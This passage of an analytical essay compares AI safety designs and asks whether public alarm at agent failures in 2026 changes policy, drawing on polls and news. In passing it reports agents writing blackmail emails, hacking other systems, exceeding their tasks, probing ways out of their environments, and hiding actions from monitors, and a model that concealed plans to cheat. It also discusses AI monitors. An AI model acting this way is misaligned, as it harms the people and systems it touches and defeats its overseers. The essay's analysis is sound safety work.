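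LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. That may be true of the Predictor, but it only answers questions, and most customers want work done. Software that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal, as in Gao's paperclip example, is an agent. Bengio and colleagues exclude such systems from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. They also specify what the data-labeling system must achieve but provide no algorithm for it, which is a large gap because the design depends on correct labels.

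LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to monitor language model agents and block harmful actions. A monitor with different training might not share the agents' blind spots, so it would be valuable even if it never became an AGI. In 2026 LawZero was still proposing experiments to test its assumptions.

### Dividing the work among limited systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggests organising AI like an institution instead of a single mind. In his "open agency" model, separate systems and people propose plans, evaluate them, choose one, carry it out and check the results.

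Suppose a city wants to reduce flooding. Several language models each draft a plan, and others look for flaws in the drafts. The council picks a plan. One system then orders the drainage work one street at a time, within a fixed budget, and another compares the results with the forecast. The goal belongs to the council, and no component needs a lasting goal of its own. The components exchange plans and criticisms as documents.

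An open agency resembles Herd's review of plans but spreads power more widely, since the system that writes a plan neither approves it nor carries it out. As with Herd's design, copies of one model might miss the same problems or collude, so the models need different training as well as different jobs.

Conjecture, a London company led by Connor Leahy, proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. This approach would also use language models, but only in ways that copy how people reason, with each step limited to roughly human ability. Many such steps together would produce a powerful result, much as a company achieves more than any employee could. Engineers should be able to trace which step produced which conclusion, but as with language model agents, the written steps may not be how a model reached its answer. The published outline gave few technical details.

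Neither proposal seems to have produced a public system that rivals the commercial coding agents. The market has moved the other way.

### Four questions about each design

| Design | Uses language models? | Where is the goal? | Can people read the reasoning? | Human knowledge and values at the start | Likely cost of making it safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model agents | Yes | In the prompt, and in trained habits | Partly, and less than before | A great deal | Low for reviewing plans; higher for keeping reasoning readable |
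| LeCun's world models | Not at the core | In built-in costs and a learned critic | No | Little | Defining every serious harm as a cost |
| Sutton and Silver's agents | Not at the core | In a reward score and what the agent learns from it | Probably not | Little or none | More supervision, so slower learning |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | No | In reward code and a learned critic | No | Only what the rewards build in | Unknown, because nobody has a safe reward |
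| Scientist AI | It works with language but has different training | Only in the surrounding software | Partly, through its intermediate statements | Much knowledge; values only as facts about people | Relabelling the data, and withholding some answers |
| Open agencies | Yes | With the people in charge | Plans and criticisms, yes | A great deal | Extra computing and delay |
| Cognitive emulation | Yes | In the task people set | Yes, if it works as intended | A great deal | Giving up any ability that people can't follow |

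Language model agents compare favourably with the designs of LeCun, Silver and Byrnes on all four questions in the table, though the costs of systems that nobody has built are guesses. The largest difference is in starting knowledge, because a language model already has an understanding of harm that the designers of a world-model system would have to build or train. However, an agent can know what people value and still not act on it, as happened when agents wrote blackmail emails.

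Language model agents compare less well with the designs chosen for safety. An open agency keeps nearly all their advantages and adds a separation of powers. Its costs are the easiest to estimate. If five models each do as much work as a single agent would, the computing bill is about five times as high. A bank might accept that to make a large payment, but few people would to book a restaurant table. Since the parts already exist, developers could start by using it for the most dangerous tasks.

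### Whether the advantages would last

Byrnes has the most serious argument against relying on language model agents. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, where the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, which here means searching for whatever actions bring about a chosen result.

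Byrnes thinks AIs that imitate people are fairly safe because most people they imitate aren't ruthless. He thinks a consequentialist system, which searches for actions that produce a desired result, is ruthless by default. Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", it might forcibly drug people, and it would treat "it's bad to lie" as "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. In his view, either they will stay that way and never reach superintelligence, or developers will find a way to push them far beyond human knowledge, which will require consequentialism and make them ruthless too. He thinks it more likely that a different design will overtake them.

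If the systems that matter most have a different design, evidence that current agents are friendly would reveal little about them. Some lessons would probably still apply, such as how to restrict permissions or build a grader that is hard to fool, but methods that depend on reading English or training a likeable character might not.

One reply is that language models already learn from results. A reader pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, so Byrnes should be less sure that imitation explains their ability. Byrnes cites several papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning, but most are from 2025, before the strongest agents of 2026. If he is wrong, the change he fears is already happening in language models, which makes studying them more useful. The Hugging Face attack could be an early example of that change.

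Another reader was moderately optimistic that developers could keep an agent's character intact by training it on good behaviour throughout its life. Byrnes doubts this because an agent that learns for centuries needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only standard that works is whether an idea gets results, and that the influence of its original training will fade as it applies that standard again and again. A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose each round of learning replaces a share e of what shapes the agent's behaviour, and a share c of the new material is character training. After n rounds, the share that comes from humane sources is:

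h = c + (1 − c)(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1 per cent and no character training, only about 5 per cent is left after 300 rounds. If character training makes up a tenth of the new material, the share is about 14 per cent and never falls below 10, which supports the reader's point that it needn't fall to zero. But the formula can't show whether a tenth is enough when kindness and success conflict, and Byrnes's argument suggests that success would usually take priority.

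A new design might also differ less from language models than Byrnes expects. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that people who say AGI needs a new paradigm should ask how new that paradigm must be. Two of the landmarks it lists, the training that produced chatbots in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024, built on the transformer of 2017. The essay is about how soon AGI will arrive, but how new the paradigm is also matters for safety. Much of today's safety work will still apply if the next step is a language model with better learning, but most of it won't if the next step is a brain-like system trained from scratch.

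Bengio and Byrnes disagree about whether imitation makes AI safer. Bengio and colleagues consider it dangerous because a system that copies people may also copy their drive to preserve themselves, while Byrnes considers it the main reason current models behave well. Evidence supports both views, since models learn both the helpful Assistant and the ruthless manager from the same training text. Bengio's worry is a reason to prefer Scientist AI to language model agents, at least for jobs that need only predictions. Byrnes's view doesn't favor any of the rivals here, because he thinks the designs of LeCun, Sutton and Silver would be ruthless from the start.

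## Whether visible blunders by weak agents give useful warning

Even if another design eventually overtakes language model agents, people will meet the agents first. Herd thinks this could make the later systems less dangerous, because clumsy agents may frighten people while there is still time to act. *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* (Herd, 2025), published in November, describes a fictional near future and gives his reasons for expecting something like it.

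### Herd's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Companies will deploy agents widely before anyone builds an AGI that could take control.
2. They will keep giving agents jobs slightly beyond what the agents can do reliably.
3. People will see the agents as beings that make decisions, not as tools.
4. The agents' failures will therefore alarm people instead of merely annoying them.
5. The alarm will change laws, research funding and the decisions of AI companies in time to matter.

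The second premise explains why blunders would stay visible as agents improve. Suppose an agent learns to handle refunds well, and another company then tries it on insurance claims. Those are harder, so the errors return. One reader objected that a company can quietly withdraw an AI from a job it does badly. Herd replied that an agent may still be worth having if it does half the work, and that managers who have dismissed their staff won't want to admit a mistake.

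The third premise relies on people's tendency to see minds in things, which Herd thinks evolved because a false alarm about a predator does less harm than missing a real one. Agents also write out their plans, so people can read how they reached a bad decision. An agent that offers a kickback to win a contract looks dishonest, even if it was only trying, badly, to do what its user asked. Herd expects people to mistake such incompetence for misalignment. He accepts that a superintelligent system wouldn't be incompetent, but thinks people will stay worried after they learn to tell the two apart.

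Several of his predictions can be checked. He imagines attitudes changing as fast as they did towards COVID between February and March 2020. He also expects frequent news of agents that hack, steal or manipulate, public calls to restrict research on superintelligence, and far more money for alignment research. He expects to be wrong about many details, and isn't sure whether public pressure would make AI developers more careful or only more defensive.

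### What the polls show

Only poll questions asked more than once can show whether opinion moved. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a series that began in 2021. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) compares two Quinnipiac University surveys taken about a year apart. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have also repeated two questions, and the results appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

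| What people in the US said | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Newsmax |
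| Advances in AI are likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Newsmax |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The Straits Times |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (voters) | about the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | Reuters |

Public opinion has turned against AI, but more slowly than Herd imagined, and most of the measured change came before the incidents of summer 2026. Pew found that concern among Americans aged 30 and over rose mainly in the two years after 2021, when hardly anyone had used an agent. Quinnipiac finished its second survey four months before the Hugging Face attack.

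The rise between August and September 2026 may be only sampling error. If two polls have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the difference between them is about:

m = √(m₁² + m₂²)

When two polls each have a 3-point margin of error, the change between them has a margin of 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be sampling error. Quinnipiac's poll has a margin of 3.3 points. If its earlier survey was equally precise, the margin on the change is 4.7 points, so the 11-point rise it found is almost certainly real.

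The unchanged 62 per cent is some evidence against Herd's argument. Between those two polls, agents broke into another company's systems and researchers warned on the news that AI might kill everyone, yet about the same share of voters thought AI could get out of control. The incidents may have made people surer of this view, or more willing to vote on it, without changing how many held it. But there was no change comparable to the one in attitudes to COVID.

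### What people are reacting to

Herd's argument relies mainly on agents that seem human and do their jobs badly. An agent can also frighten people by being good at something dangerous.

Some people do worry about human-like AI. In August 2025, two thirds of Americans feared that people would give up relationships with one another for AI companions, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). But this worry is more about companion chatbots than agents that do office work, and one survey can't show whether it has grown. The uncanniness of agents may unsettle the people who work with them, but national polls show little sign of it.

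Incompetent AI seems to make people cautious more than alarmed. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that only 21 per cent of Americans trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, yet 51 per cent used AI to research topics, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. If unreliability frightened people, more would presumably have stopped using it. The agents Claudius and Luna made ordinary errors that mostly cost their owners money, and stories about such errors are more likely to amuse people than to change how they vote.

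Dangerous competence fits the events of 2026 better. In October, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, while only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The summer's attacks probably contributed to the fear of hacking, but there is no earlier figure to show by how much.

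Worry about jobs seems to have moved more people than any of this. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people pessimistic about job opportunities rose by 14 points in a year, more than the share who expect harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear of losing one's job to AI is also mostly a reaction to competence, though competence of an ordinary kind. Herd would add that employers may replace people with agents that do the work worse, but the polls had no question about whether people fear competent agents or poor ones.

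People also object to data centres because of electricity, water and noise, which have little to do with how agents behave. In an August 2026 survey, 65 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When researchers asked people to explain their views, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 13 per cent voiced a broad distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

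### The alarm of September 2026

Agent failures had a clearer effect on companies and politicians. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The Hugging Face attack had already rattled Washington, and by the next day politicians from both parties were voicing alarm, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. President Trump responded by calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

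It is hard to separate the effect of the agents' behaviour from the effect of people's warnings about it. On 9 September, two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body develop ways to track and control agents. But Congress was working on AI safety before the attack. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require the largest developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. It grew out of a draft published on 4 June, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so the attack added urgency to a proposal that already existed.

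OpenAI reacted more directly by pausing training. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* reports two pauses in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the second in late September, hours after disclosing that it was investigating agents that had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. It resumed training on 1 October. These pauses are the best evidence for Herd's fifth premise, since misbehaviour by agents changed what a leading developer did within weeks. But they were short, and OpenAI decided when to end them.

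On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. One clause says models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that this followed disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The clause looks like a response to what agents had done, but the accord creates no legal duties.

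### Whether people will keep taking failures seriously

People may get used to failures. The steady 62 per cent and the levelling off among older Americans are consistent with this, but also with people having already made up their minds. Concern among adults under 30 was still rising in June 2026, when it reached 55 per cent. The polls so far show that alarm can stop growing, but they don't show that repeated incidents reduce it.

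Clumsy agents might also make the danger look ridiculous. One of Herd's readers pointed out that people already laugh at language models for playing chess badly and conclude that AI is a sham. Herd agrees that incompetence gives people a comforting excuse to deny that AI will improve. Even a serious attack can support that view. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI, which he says took a common technology, removed its restrictions and released it into a poorly contained test. He sees the attack as the result of a company's recklessness rather than a step towards superintelligence. The polls suggest that few Americans find AI reassuring, but many seem to share his focus on nearer harms, since twice as many see a high risk of hacking as see a high risk of extinction.

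How much a failure should worry anyone depends on what it reveals. Suppose the question is whether an agent is misaligned or merely incompetent. Bayes' rule gives:

odds after = odds before × P(failure | misaligned) / P(failure | merely incompetent)

A misaligned agent running a shop is about as likely to forget the staff rota as an incompetent one, so the mistake barely changes the odds that the agent is misaligned. Knowingly getting round a restriction is stronger evidence. If a misaligned agent were four times as likely to do it (an invented figure), seeing it would raise the odds of misalignment from 1 to 4 to even. A public that reacts to both failures in the same way will be alarmed by weak evidence. It may also relax when agents stop making silly mistakes, although a misaligned agent is more dangerous when it is competent. Herd expects people to stay worried, but we can't yet tell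 whether they would after the silly mistakes stop, because agents still make them.

Failures also have to become public. *Slopworld 2035*, a fictional story on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a faulty design bot that impresses the public because its maker secretly has underpaid workers take over whenever a customer gets frustrated. Several real incidents came to light only because somebody went looking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour by its agents.

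### Repairs that leave deeper faults

Developers tend to fix the failures that people notice. After the September incident, OpenAI blocked internet access during training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Yet on 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

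A good response to an incident can fix more than the visible fault if the developer or an outsider searches for related ones. Repairing agents through training is more worrying. When OpenAI punished a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model learned to leave out the plans and kept cheating. A developer who did the same with agents' embarrassing mistakes might remove the warning without fixing the problem.

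### From alarm to policy

Herd hopes that public pressure will make people more careful with the first dangerous systems. A reader pointed out that in the scenario *AI 2027* the public strongly opposes AI, but the race to build it continues. Herd replied that AGI arrives more slowly in his scenario, which gives people more time to see agents fail. He accepts that regulation may still come too late.

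By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Democrats had won both houses in November. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the question as also covering AI, so the poll can't distinguish fear of agents from anger about electricity bills.

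Legislators have moved faster on electricity bills than on AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a measure on federal permits and protections for electricity customers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no consensus on a safety law. Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stricter rules have the support of 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans, but Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry.

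CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. That is more than existed before the summer, but the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

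Money for alignment research is harder to trace. Herd predicted a large increase, but in September 2026 he published a post called "Almost nobody is funded to figure out what work would solve alignment". Any new money had apparently not reached the work he considers most neglected.

Another reader doubted that public blunders would reveal much about the most dangerous systems, because companies and governments would keep those secret. Herd agreed that the argument depends largely on how far public models lag behind private ones. For example, the public couldn't have learned from watching an agent run a shop that unreleased models could help find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The US government announced on 2 December that AI companies had found such weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models,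 and that they would not publish their methods.

That warning nevertheless led to quick action, although no blunder had occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. It helped that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already issued replacement standards, so officials could tell companies exactly what to do. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the same institute to develop guidelines for agents that exceed their authority.
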